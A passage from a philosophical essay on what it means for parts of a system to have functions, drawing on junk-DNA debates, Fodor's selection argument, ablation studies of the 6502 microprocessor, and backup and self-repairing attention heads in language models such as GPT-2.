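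Weiskopf also argues that the model's layers needn't match separate areas of the brain, as long as the brain reliably carries out the right processes in the right causal order. The structures responsible can overlap or be spread out. Researchers have linked some components of a different model, of how people learn categories, to brain regions. For example, they link the hippocampus to the creation of new clusters of remembered examples. Weiskopf points out that this is at best one of the hippocampus's many functions.

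Two later papers narrow the dispute. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with arguments about what they ought to be. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, thinks their argument succeeds for a full explanation of a particular piece of behaviour, since everything that made a difference to it is then relevant, including the structures, but fails for some other explanations. In a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of numbers and then had to say whether a further number had been on it. They took equally long whether the answer was yes or no. If they had stopped searching when they found a match, "yes" should have been quicker, so they apparently checked the whole list every time. That explains the equal times without mentioning any brain structures.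 Rumana adds that psychologists analyse tasks as well as people, and that functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation if one can define a task independently of whatever performs it.

Sternberg's experiment is a convincing example, but the explanation, like one of Fodor's phase-one theories, leaves the mechanism open. The brain might have one component for comparing numbers, several identical ones, or none. Defenders of autonomy therefore have even less reason than Piccinini and Craver to expect each step in a correct analysis to have its own part.

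### The four claims about parts

Neither account of function supports the claim that every part of a system has one. On Cummins's account, a part has no function relative to an analysis that doesn't include it. An analysis of the bicycle's weight would include its empty lamp bracket, but the weight is just the sum of the parts' weights, so that analysis fails Cummins's conditions as badly as the analysis of circulatory noise does. On the selected-effect account, a part can lose its function when natural selection stops favouring it for what it once did.

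Both accounts allow for duplicate parts. A person's two kidneys have the same causal role, and natural selection favoured both for the same effect. Cummins's conditions require the capacities of the parts to differ from the capacity of the whole, but the parts needn't differ from one another. A computer's memory cells satisfy this even if they are all identical.

Both accounts also allow a part to have more than one function. A worker can have one function in making radios and another in making clocks, and an organ can owe its survival to several of its effects.

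The accounts differ over whether a part's function stays the same everywhere. For Cummins, it can change with the capacity being explained, and even within one recipe, since stirring may first mix the ingredients and later stop them sticking to the pot. The selected-effect account gives some support to the idea that function stays the same, because a heart has the same history of selection whether the animal is running, asleep or dying. But this stability depends on the type of part having a settled history of selection, and the same type of part can have different functions in different species, as wings do in pigeons and penguins.

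### One neuron, several functions

The causal-role account is easy to apply to an artificial neuron because it doesn't require a history. (Whether a neuron can also have a selected effect depends on whether training counts as selection.) For example, a neuron in a language model might be active whenever the text is in German. Later layers might use its activation to raise the scores of German words, and also to write "3,5" instead of "3.5", since Germans use a decimal comma. The neuron's function relative to the model's capacity to continue German sentences is to favour German vocabulary, and its function relative to the capacity to write numbers correctly is to favour the comma. It has no function relative to the capacity to do sums in English.

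Whether this neuron has only one function, detecting German, depends on what a researcher means by "function". Craver distinguishes two kinds of description. One can say that the heart contracts, which it could do outside the body, or that it circulates blood, which it can do only with blood and vessels in the right places. Similarly, the neuron does one thing, which is to output a large number when it receives certain inputs, but it has two roles because that number has two uses elsewhere. A label such as "German text" doesn't make clear which kind of description the researcher intends.

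The capacity may also be unwelcome. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. These neurons presumably also help CLIP match pictures with words, which it does well, so it would be hard to call them broken. Craver's reply about diseased kidneys relied on comparing them with a large population of kidneys. One can compare a damaged copy of CLIP with an intact copy, but these neurons behave this way in the intact one.

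Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study trained AI systems much as biologists study organisms. Existing methods often explain a single output, for example by showing which parts of a photograph influenced its classification. That doesn't reveal how the system as a whole works, or how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. To find that out, researchers have to break the system's behaviour down into simpler functions, find the components that perform them, and test the result by intervening or rebuilding. Like Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, they expect components to take on specialised roles during training, but a component could be a group of neurons across several layers, or a pattern spread over many.

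Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020 and 2021 on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what they seemed to detect. One family seemed to detect curves. These neurons might have been responding only to a few particular curved objects, so the team tested them on artificial curves and found that they responded whatever the colour or filling. The team then traced the connections back to the input. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 adjustable numbers. One of the researchers then used this description to set the weights of a similar network by hand, and its neurons responded to images much as the originals did.

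This is strong evidence about how the network detects curves, but weaker evidence about what curve detection contributes to classifying dogs or cars, because the rebuilt network only had to reproduce the curve detectors' responses. The curve detectors differ from one another mainly in the orientation of the curves they detect, so they are duplicates if the description is just "detects curves", but each has a distinguishing function if the description includes the angle.

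Kästner and Crook respond to the objection that a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers may be too large to understand by pointing out that the same patterns can recur many times and that researchers needn't explain every number. To the objection that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work, they reply that researchers can read off every connection in an artificial network and repeat any experiment exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. The objection closest to Fodor's point is that neural networks may not divide into components with different functions. Kästner and Crook agree that functions shouldn't be expected to match neurons or layers neatly. But they think that systems can be decomposable to different degrees, that InceptionV1 is decomposable enough for the method to be useful, and that the only way to find out about another network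 is to try.

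## The genome: parts without a function in a system shaped by selection

Concluding that each part of a working system has a function requires an extra premise, and natural selection looks like a good source for one. If selection acted on an organism's ancestors for millions of years, one might expect it to have removed the useless parts. Biologists have argued about this for decades, first over visible parts such as chins and then over DNA.

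### The mosaics in St Mark's

The great dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, point out that a dome on rounded arches has to have spandrels, whether or not anyone decorates them. Each of the four spandrels under this dome contains a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrowest part of the space. The design fits so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

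Gould and Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of the visitor's mistake. They said that biologists divide an animal into traits and explain each one as the best design that natural selection could produce for some purpose. If an explanation fails, biologists look for another of the same kind. But the division into traits can itself be wrong. A chin looks like a separate thing, but Gould and Lewontin describe it as the product of two growing regions of the jaw. If selection acted only on how those regions grow, the chin has no purpose of its own, like the gap between two fingers.

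A part can exist without selection having favoured it for anything. Harmful mutations sometimes spread by luck, and a new mutation that gives its carriers a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established. A part can also be a side effect of selection for something else. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but they may have shrunk simply because of how their growth was tied to that of its head and hind legs.

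A side effect can become useful later. The shells of many clams and snails have a pattern of V-shaped lines, often hidden because the animal lives buried in sediment. The pattern seems to come from the way shells grow, and it probably does nothing for most of the species that have it. In one flattened species of clam, though, it forms translucent windows in the shell, and algae that live inside the clam grow beneath them.

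The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied that trying a second hypothesis when the first one fails is normal science. People who studied how birds find their way tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), Mayr adds that asking what a part is for has been enormously productive. Asking why veins have valves, for example, helped Harvey discover that blood circulates. In Mayr's view, biologists can show that selection would favour a feature but can probably never prove that it arose by chance, so they should turn to chance only after other explanations have failed. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) goes further and argues that the supposed defects of this approach are essential to any research programme based on a theory like natural selection.

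Mayr gives a good reason to ask what each part is for, but no reason to think there is always an answer. He agrees that looking for a separate purpose in ever smaller traits would be absurd, and he allows that a feature may turn out to be a by-product. His rule about chance is harder to defend, because a biologist can always test one more purpose and, by following the rule strictly, may never conclude that a part has none.

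### The 80% claim

Only about 1.2% of the human genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when genes are active, but nearly half of the genome consists of recognisable repeated sequences, and much of it has no known use. Geneticists call DNA that contributes nothing to the organism "junk DNA". *Splendor and misery of adaptation* describes a "visceral reaction of denial" among biologists who expected selection to eliminate anything useless.

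The ENCODE project, a consortium that catalogues the working parts of the genome, seemed to prove these biologists right. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012) assigned biochemical functions to 80% of our DNA. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a definite product, such as a protein, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature. The consortium looked for signatures in 147 cell types, and a stretch of DNA needed only one signature in any of them to count as functional.

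| Evidence in at least one type of cell | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the signatures | 80.4% |
| RNA copies of the DNA | 62% |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around | 56.1% |
| Open stretches that enzymes can easily reach | 15.2% |
| Binding by proteins that regulate genes | 8.1% |

These categories overlap. Most of the 80% comes from the two broadest ones, and without RNA and the broad histone marks the total falls to 44.2%. The same paper cites comparisons between species which suggest that selection is removing harmful mutations from 3–8% of the genome. This process, called purifying selection, is a sign that the exact sequence matters to the organism.

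The following year, the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues accused the consortium of flawed reasoning and said that most comparisons between species put the functional share below 15%, according to the Science News article *Reports of junk DNA’s ‘demise’ were based on junky logic*. *On causal roles and selected effects* describes one logical mistake. Genes that matter to the organism have these biochemical signatures, but it doesn't follow that everything with the signatures matters. Cells are noisy, so proteins sometimes bind to DNA by accident and enzymes sometimes copy useless stretches of it into RNA.

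### Onions and lungfish

Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, imagines repeating the ENCODE project on a lungfish, which has roughly 30 times as much DNA as a person. If the lungfish had about as many functional elements as a human, the rest of its DNA would be junk, or at most would do something structural that doesn't depend on the sequence.

If the number of elements instead rose with the size of the genome, lungfish might be more complex than we are, ENCODE's definition might count many sites that do nothing for the animal, or larger genomes might spread the same functions over more DNA. Doolittle thought there were good cases for the last two. Either would count against the view that each element has its own function, because many elements would have no function or only a share of one.

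*The Case for Junk DNA* uses the onion in the same way. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, so anyone who thinks nearly all of our DNA is needed has to explain why an onion needs so much more.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended the view that most of the genome is functional. One of their objections is that some species have large genomes because they carry extra sets of chromosomes. That doesn't explain the onion's large genome, since the onion has the usual two sets. Their other objection is better. To detect purifying selection, researchers compare a sequence with DNA that they assume is not under selection, often the remains of old repeats. If some of those repeats are functional, the comparison makes selection look rarer than it is.

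The consortium's own scientists later partly retreated. In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) say that function has no universal definition and that biochemical signatures can't prove function on their own. For example, the protein GATA1 has to bind to certain sites for red blood cells to develop properly, but it also binds to many others where it has no detectable effect.

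Kellis and colleagues also defend the search for functions that comparing species or deleting DNA can miss. Comparing species does not help find functional sequences that only humans have. Deleting a sequence may not reveal its function, because another sequence may do the same job. Animals have sometimes shown no visible harm after losing large sequences that evolution had preserved. Kellis and colleagues estimate that perhaps 12–15% of the human genome is under purifying selection, up from an older estimate of 5%, and suggest that recent human evolution may add several more percentage points.

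Later estimates remain far below 80%. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* estimates that 3–15% of the genome is under purifying selection, and the higher figures come from methods that allow for fast-evolving sequences. ENCODE has also changed its wording. By 2020, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* required biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles" in regulating genes, and *Perspectives on ENCODE* described nearly a million human sites as candidates that may have a function. In August 2026, *Genomic indicators of gene function* reversed Mayr's rule by treating junk as the default hypothesis, so a biologist who thinks a stretch of DNA has a function has to show that it does.

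### Two meanings of "functional"

Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "function". Graur and Doolittle meant selected-effect functions, the effects that led selection to keep a sequence. ENCODE meant something closer to causal roles. Both sides could be right about the DNA, because in principle 80% of the genome could be biochemically active while selection maintains only 10% of it.

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, propose saying that all genomic structures have effects but only some have functions. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* illustrates the difference with a car accident in which the hood injures a pedestrian and the pedestrian dents the hood, but neither effect is a function of what caused it.

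But ENCODE's definition is also too loose by Cummins's standard, since "a protein binds here in liver cells" doesn't identify a capacity to be explained. A biologist could supply one, but it could be harmful. For example, certain repeated sequences cause Huntington's disease, so they have a causal-role function relative to the development of that disease. For most of the 80%, ENCODE had observed only that something happens at that place and had not done a functional analysis.

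Choosing a definition doesn't settle the whole dispute, because Mattick and Dinger also disagreed with the critics about a question of fact, which is how much DNA makes a difference to the organism. In an interview, *The Philosophical Approach*, Doolittle suggested that many biologists assume every letter of the genome is there for a reason, as if natural selection had replaced a God who makes no junk. The genome is good evidence against that assumption, because most of the organism's DNA seems to serve no purpose for it, even though selection shaped the whole organism.

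### Fodor's frogs

All of this assumes that selection can favour a part *for* one of its effects. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor denies that the theory of natural selection can make sense of this.

Frogs snap at flies. Suppose that in some pond every fly is a small black dot and every small black dot is a fly. The frogs that snap at flies are then the same frogs that snap at black dots, so if selection favours the first, it also favours the second. But "selection for" is supposed to distinguish the two, so that selection could favour snapping because it catches flies and not because it catches dots.

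Fodor compares this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The ones that fetch the best price happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price, not roots, because she would breed zinnias with short roots if those sold best. Telling which trait is selected for therefore depends on what would happen if the two traits didn't occur together. For the frogs, we have to imagine a pond where most of the black dots are metal pellets, so that snapping at flies would still be useful but snapping at dots would not.

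Fodor asks what could make such claims about imaginary ponds true, and he can think of only two answers. One is an agent with something in mind, like the grandmother, but natural selection has no mind. The other is a law about which traits win. Fodor doubts that there are any such laws, because a trait's value depends heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide in green surroundings, but it isn't an advantage if the animal then can't find a mate. He concludes that natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they have.

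If Fodor were right, the selected-effect account would have a serious problem. Hearts that pump also thump, so selection couldn't favour them for pumping and not for thumping.

The main reply is that two traits can always occur together while only one of them makes a difference. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a sorting machine. In Fodor's version, someone pours pebbles through a filter with round holes. All the round pebbles are red and none of the square ones are, so only red pebbles get through. The filter sorts by shape, not colour, even though it has no intentions, and we can see this without a general law about pebbles.

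Fodor accepts that the filter's structure determines what it sorts for. He objects that this is mechanics, not natural selection, because the pebbles don't compete and the filter would treat a single pebble the same way. But his concession seems to defeat his argument, because animals also live or die through particular mechanisms, and these can determine which effect mattered even if no general law does. For example, a patient can survive with a silent mechanical pump but not with a recording of a heartbeat, because survival depends on the heart's pumping and not its sound.

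The frog is a harder case than the heart because both properties of the fly matter. Its small dark shape triggers the snap, and its nutrients make the snap worthwhile. Once we know this, we know how the mechanism works and why it spread. Philosophers can still argue over whether the mechanism's function is to detect flies, food or small dark things, but they aren't disagreeing about these facts.

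### Is training a kind of selection?

Evolution didn't produce artificial neural networks, but training did, and training keeps what works. The usual method is gradient descent. A number called the loss, L, measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, training changes every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss would rise if w alone increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step.

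*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls gradient descent a form of artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection. One objection is that mutations are random, whereas changes to the weights follow the gradient. The paper replies that allowing a biased search does little harm.

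A bigger difference is that ordinary training has no population of rival networks, some of which die out while others leave descendants. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares training to mechanics, with a single model moving through the space of possible weights as if pushed by forces. Neander's definition doesn't apply because it refers to ancestors and genes.

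Other accounts are less strict. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that functions can come from natural selection, from helping a system persist, or from learning by feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers how this might apply to language models. In the first stage of training, success means predicting the next piece of text. Many models then go through a further stage, in which a separate network trained on human preferences scores their answers. Both stages seem best described as learning by feedback, which doesn't require a population. Whether this is called selection matters less than whether training kept or strengthened a part because of one of its effects, which can be true of a weight.

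In one way, training is better suited than evolution to giving each part a function. An animal survives or dies as a whole, so its useless traits are inherited along with its useful ones, whereas gradient descent corrects each weight individually. But each correction depends on the current values of all the other weights, so individual correction doesn't guarantee that each weight will have its own function.

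The problem Fodor raised about the frog also arises here. Suppose every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, and no other photograph does. A neuron that responds to grass would lower the loss exactly as much as one that responds to cows. A researcher can edit the photographs to find out which of the two activates the neuron, but people could still disagree about whether training gave it the function of detecting grass or of detecting cows by means of grass.

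Some philosophers are more cautious about what a history of selection can explain. Teleosemantics is the theory that an inner state gets its meaning from its function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that this theory explains what such states mean in a system that already uses them, but not how a system comes to use them. If so, researchers who know how a network was trained still have to show that later layers use a neuron's activation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly holds that a representation's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that interpret it.

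Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out three conditions that a component of a language model must meet to represent a property. The component's activation must carry information about the property, the model must use this information in its task, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test all three directly on a finished model without knowing how training produced it.

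### Neurons that training left behind

Even if training gives parts functions, it can leave some neurons without one. Suppose a neuron's activation function turns negative sums into zero, and its sum is negative for every training example. Its activation is then zero on all of them, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, and the gradient for each weight is zero. The neuron therefore has no trained function. An unusual input may still activate it after training, and it would then affect the output through weights that training never adjusted for that purpose.

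A neuron that merely accompanies a useful one is a more interesting case. Imagine two neurons that both output 1 for German text and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies their activations by weights v₁ and v₂ and adds the results, and for German text the total should be 1. Let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − v₁ − v₂)²

The gradient is the same for both weights, −(1 − v₁ − v₂). If both start at zero, they grow at the same rate until each reaches 0.5. Training then produces two neurons with the same function.

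Now suppose that v₁ had already reached 1 before the second neuron began to respond to German. The error is then zero, so the gradient is zero and v₂ stays at 0. Like the heart's thump, the second neuron always accompanies the useful activity but contributes nothing to it. Someone who labelled neurons by what activates them would label both "German text".

Remnants can arise when developers train a model in stages. A neuron might help to predict insults in the first stage, and further training might then change the later layers so that they no longer use its output, even though it still responds to insults. The neuron keeps its old function if functions depend on the whole history of training, but if only recent training counts, it has lost that function, as penguins' wings lost the function of flying. On the causal-role account, it has no function in the finished model, at least with respect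 to the model's outputs.

Some remnants may still be hard to remove. Mayr mentions the gill arches of mammalian embryos, which no longer serve their original purpose but persist because the embryo's development has come to depend on them. Later neurons could likewise come to depend on an old neuron's activation, which would give the old neuron a new role.

Neural network researchers are better placed than biologists to find out which of these things happened. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, whereas biologists can't observe the ancestors of penguins. But the records only help if the developer saved and shares them. Researchers who have only the finished model can't tell a remnant from a neuron that training never used, and have to work out what the model's parts do now.

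## Removing parts from a microprocessor and a language model

The most direct way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what changes. Neurologists learn from patients with brain damage, geneticists switch off genes, and interpretability researchers delete a neuron or an attention head or replace its activation with an uninformative value, which they call ablation. Recording a part's activity can't show that the part makes a difference, but ablation can. People then often argue like this:

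Premise 1: With part P in place, the system does F.

Premise 2: Without P, the system doesn't do F.

Conclusion: The function of P is to do F.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Also, P may have something to do with F even if the system still does F without P.

### The howling radio

Around 1960 the psychologist Richard Gregory gave a counterexample to the first argument. Removing a resistor from a radio can make the radio howl. The radio was quiet with the resistor and isn't quiet without it, so by that argument the resistor's function is to suppress howls. But a resistor only limits an electric current. This one might have stopped an amplifier's output from feeding back into its input and growing louder each time, which is also why a microphone howls when it's too close to a loudspeaker. An identical resistor elsewhere in the radio might protect the bulb behind the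 dial.

In Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing φ if its doing φ helps to explain how the system does ψ. An ablation tests whether the system can still do ψ without the part, and the mistake is to conclude that ψ is the part's function. Playing without howling is something the whole radio does. The resistor limits the current at one point in the circuit, and nobody can learn that just from hearing the howl.

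Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, calls this a functional localisation fallacy. A car engine sputters without its spark plugs, so the same reasoning would make spark plugs "sputter suppressors". Wimsatt adds that people make the same mistake in reverse when they assume that a part's function is whatever the system does when someone stimulates that part. He also credits Gregory with the point that the failure people notice may only be the most obvious one. The part may matter more to something the experimenters didn't test.

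Wimsatt lists the assumption that parts and functions match one to one as a related fallacy. People who assume this stop looking once they have found one function. For example, researchers knew that haemoglobin carries oxygen before they found a region of it that seems to help carry a form of nitric oxide. People also overlook parts that were present throughout the experiment. If removing one part stops the system from doing F, many parts that nobody removed may be just as necessary.

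Some early geneticists were careful about what they meant by calling a trait the product of a gene. Wimsatt quotes Thomas Hunt Morgan, who wrote in 1916 that the phrase means only that the trait is "the most conspicuous effect" of that gene.

In an earlier version of the list, in the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997), Wimsatt grants that each of these inferences works in sufficiently simple cases. If each lamp in a row has its own switch, removing a switch and seeing which lamp goes dark shows what the switch was for. This works because the lamps are wired separately. Someone who reasons the same way about a radio or a brain needs evidence that its parts are also wired separately.

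### Three games on one chip

Most of us can see that the resistor isn't a howl suppressor because we already know roughly how radios work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the same idea to the MOS 6502, a much more complicated machine that engineers also understand completely. They studied this processor, used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines, with methods that neuroscientists use on brains, and checked the results against what was already known about how it works.

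Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A transistor is a tiny switch that lets one electrical signal control another. A computer can use this wiring to simulate every transistor accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of the chip. They removed each transistor in turn and recorded whether the processor could still start each game and draw it on the screen.

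| Result of removing the transistor | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| None of the games starts | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| One or two of the games fail | 385 | 11.0% |

Some of the 385 transistors each stopped only one game when removed. Jonas and Kording write that it would be "grossly misleading" to call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game.

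Suppose one transistor helps the processor add binary numbers by carrying a 1 from the fourth digit to the fifth. A game that never needs this carry while it starts up will start without the transistor. Another game might use the carry to calculate the location of its next instruction. Without the transistor, the processor would look in the wrong place and the game would crash. The transistor does the same thing in both games. Whether a game needs it depends on the numbers the processor adds while running that game, and a fourth game might need a different set of transistors.

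The chip's history also rules out a Donkey Kong transistor. The 6502 went on sale in 1975 and Donkey Kong came out in 1981, so the designers can't have included any transistor for the game. On the causal-role account, our transistor does have a function relative to starting Donkey Kong, but that function is to carry a 1, and the transistor has the same function relative to anything else that needs the carry.

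The 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game may do very different things, since a fault in either the processor's clock or the circuit that reads instructions would stop everything. The 1,565 whose removal made no difference aren't necessarily idle. Jonas and Kording started the games but didn't play them, so a transistor could easily belong to an operation that none of the three games needed in the first few moments.

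Recording the transistors' activity didn't solve the problem. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they show is directly related to how bright the pixel should be, and they suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. A neuroscientist who found a neuron with the same pattern might have described it as tuned to brightness.

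The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had already made fun of this style of research. He imagined biologists who shoot metal particles at many identical radios and try to work out which damaged component goes with which fault.

### Better tasks and better parts

One reply to Jonas and Kording is that a chip is too unlike a brain. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski considered the study provocative but misleading. Jonas and Kording accept that the two differ greatly. Engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved, and brains seem to have much more redundancy. Some of these differences could make a method work better on a brain than on a chip. But redundancy makes the results of removing parts harder to interpret, so it hardly helps defend removing parts as a method.

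A better reply is that the tasks were badly chosen. Starting a video game uses many kinds of operation, so when a game fails to start, it is hard to tell which one went wrong. Jonas and Kording agree, and suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step.

The carry transistor shows how much this could help. Suppose the processor only adds small numbers, and we record its answers instead of just whether it works. Without the transistor, 5 + 2 still makes 7, because in binary 101 + 010 = 111 and nothing is carried. But 15 + 1 makes 0 instead of 16, because 1111 + 0001 should make 10000 and the leading 1 is missing. If we test many chosen sums and errors occur in exactly those that carry a 1 from the fourth digit to the fifth, that pattern is very good evidence for what the transistor contributes, and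 much better evidence than the fact that the processor failed.

However, someone has to think of addition before they can look for it. Jonas and Kording note that researchers might be able to look for an adder if they already understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one region of the chip. Researchers who study an unfamiliar system may not have a good list of operations to test.

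They may also have chosen the wrong parts to remove. Engineers understand the 6502 by dividing it into registers that hold numbers, a decoder that interprets instructions, and an arithmetic unit, and most of the time they ignore its 3,510 individual transistors. Jonas and Kording allow that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip that works alongside the processor, might roughly separate functions, but they don't think knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it.

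Some of their other methods did recover real structure. An analysis of the wiring picked out the transistors that store data from one tick of the clock to the next. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time, and some matched the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. A third was used to test whether activity in one region predicted later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of its calculations, but did not detect that the accumulator affects the registers. Jonas and Kording could tell the correct findings from the mistakes only because they already knew how the chip worked.

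Nobody has that advantage with a brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know whether a brain divides into a hierarchy of modules as a chip does. Even a division that works well can mislead people. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Wimsatt also counts it as a functional localisation fallacy to conclude from one division's success that its parts are all that matters.

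The chip also complicates the comparison with the five pressure sensors, which had no distinguishing functions because swapping any two would change nothing. All the transistors on the 6502 are of one physical type, so swapping two of them would presumably change nothing either. But removing a transistor from the clock has different effects from removing one from the adder, whereas removing any one of the sensors has the same effect. Identical parts can therefore have different functions if their connections differ.

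### Backup heads in GPT-2

The carry transistor is necessary for things that aren't its function. Other parts, such as Cummins's left kidney and some attention heads in language models, do a job that the system can still do without them.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John", and the researchers identified 26 of its 144 attention heads that contribute to this. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

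The researchers also tested the copying without removing any heads. They gave each head a name to attend to and checked whether the head's output raised that name's score. The three name movers did this more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test measures what the heads themselves do, which removing transistors couldn't measure.

When the researchers then removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied the name instead. Somebody who had started by removing the three name movers would probably have decided that those heads had little to do with the task.

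A simpler system shows why this happens. Let A and B be two parts that each output 1 when they copy the name and 0 when they don't, and suppose that the system succeeds if at least one of them outputs 1. There are four possible experiments:

| Parts removed | Does the system succeed? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

Suppose a system keeps an ability when either of two parts is removed, but loses it when both are. Adding up the effects of the separate removals gives zero, even though the pair is essential. An alternative is to remove the parts one after the other and average each part's effect over both orders. The ability is lost only at the second removal, and each part is second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. This measures importance more fairly, but it still doesn't describe what either part does.

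The table is also the same for two different systems. In one, A and B are duplicates that both copy the name every time. In the other, A does the copying and B stays at 0 unless A is missing. Both systems succeed when nothing is removed or when only A or only B is removed, and they fail when A and B are both removed. No removal experiment of this kind can distinguish a pair of duplicates from a main part and its backup, but recording what B does in the intact system would.

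Testing pairs would at least show that A and B matter, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the 6502 has more than six million pairs of transistors. Researchers therefore often test a sample. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover when part of the input is corrupted, removes random groups of four, six or all eight of the heads in a layer to test whether the recovery depends on particular heads. It tries three groups of each size in each layer. Removing all eight includes any two heads in that layer that back each other up, but it can't show which two they are. Because the study works on one layer at a time, it never removes a head together with a backup in another layer.

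### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues report a similar result for whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. They named the effect after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

This affects how researchers measure importance. The *direct* effect of a layer or head is how much its own output raises or lowers the final score of a word. The *total* effect is how much that score changes when the layer or head is removed and everything after it can respond. If nothing later responded, the two effects would be the same. *The Hydra Effect* found them much less correlated than one would naively expect, so a list of the most important parts can be quite different depending on the measure.

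The model might have learned this during training. Developers often use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. OpenAI used dropout on GPT-2, so training could have strengthened the backup heads because they filled in for missing ones. In that case, filling in would be a function of these heads even on something like the selected-effect account. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. Perhaps a backup is useful in ordinary text because the main heads sometimes fail on their own. This is a guess, and the backup could also be a side effect of something else.

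Rushing and Nanda tested the effect more broadly. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), they removed individual attention heads from several models, including Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the kind of text it was trained on. They compared the change in the correct word's score with the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

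For example, suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the correct word. Removing the head changes its direct effect by −2 but changes the score by only −0.5. The self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, so the rest of the model has made up three quarters of the loss.

A head has little effect on most tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated when the head was removed. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot, leaving the score higher than before the removal.

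Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before the model works out its final scores, it divides the vector in the residual stream by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything the other parts contributed counts for more, even though none of them has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

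Some neurons contribute to the recovery because they normally lower the score of whatever word the earlier heads have favoured. When the head is removed, that score starts out lower, so the neurons reduce it less and it partly recovers. McGrath and colleagues also found late layers that push down the score of the most likely word. The neurons may be doing the same thing as before on a different input. Calling them backups would be another case of the functional localisation fallacy, because it would name them after a change that follows the removal of another part.

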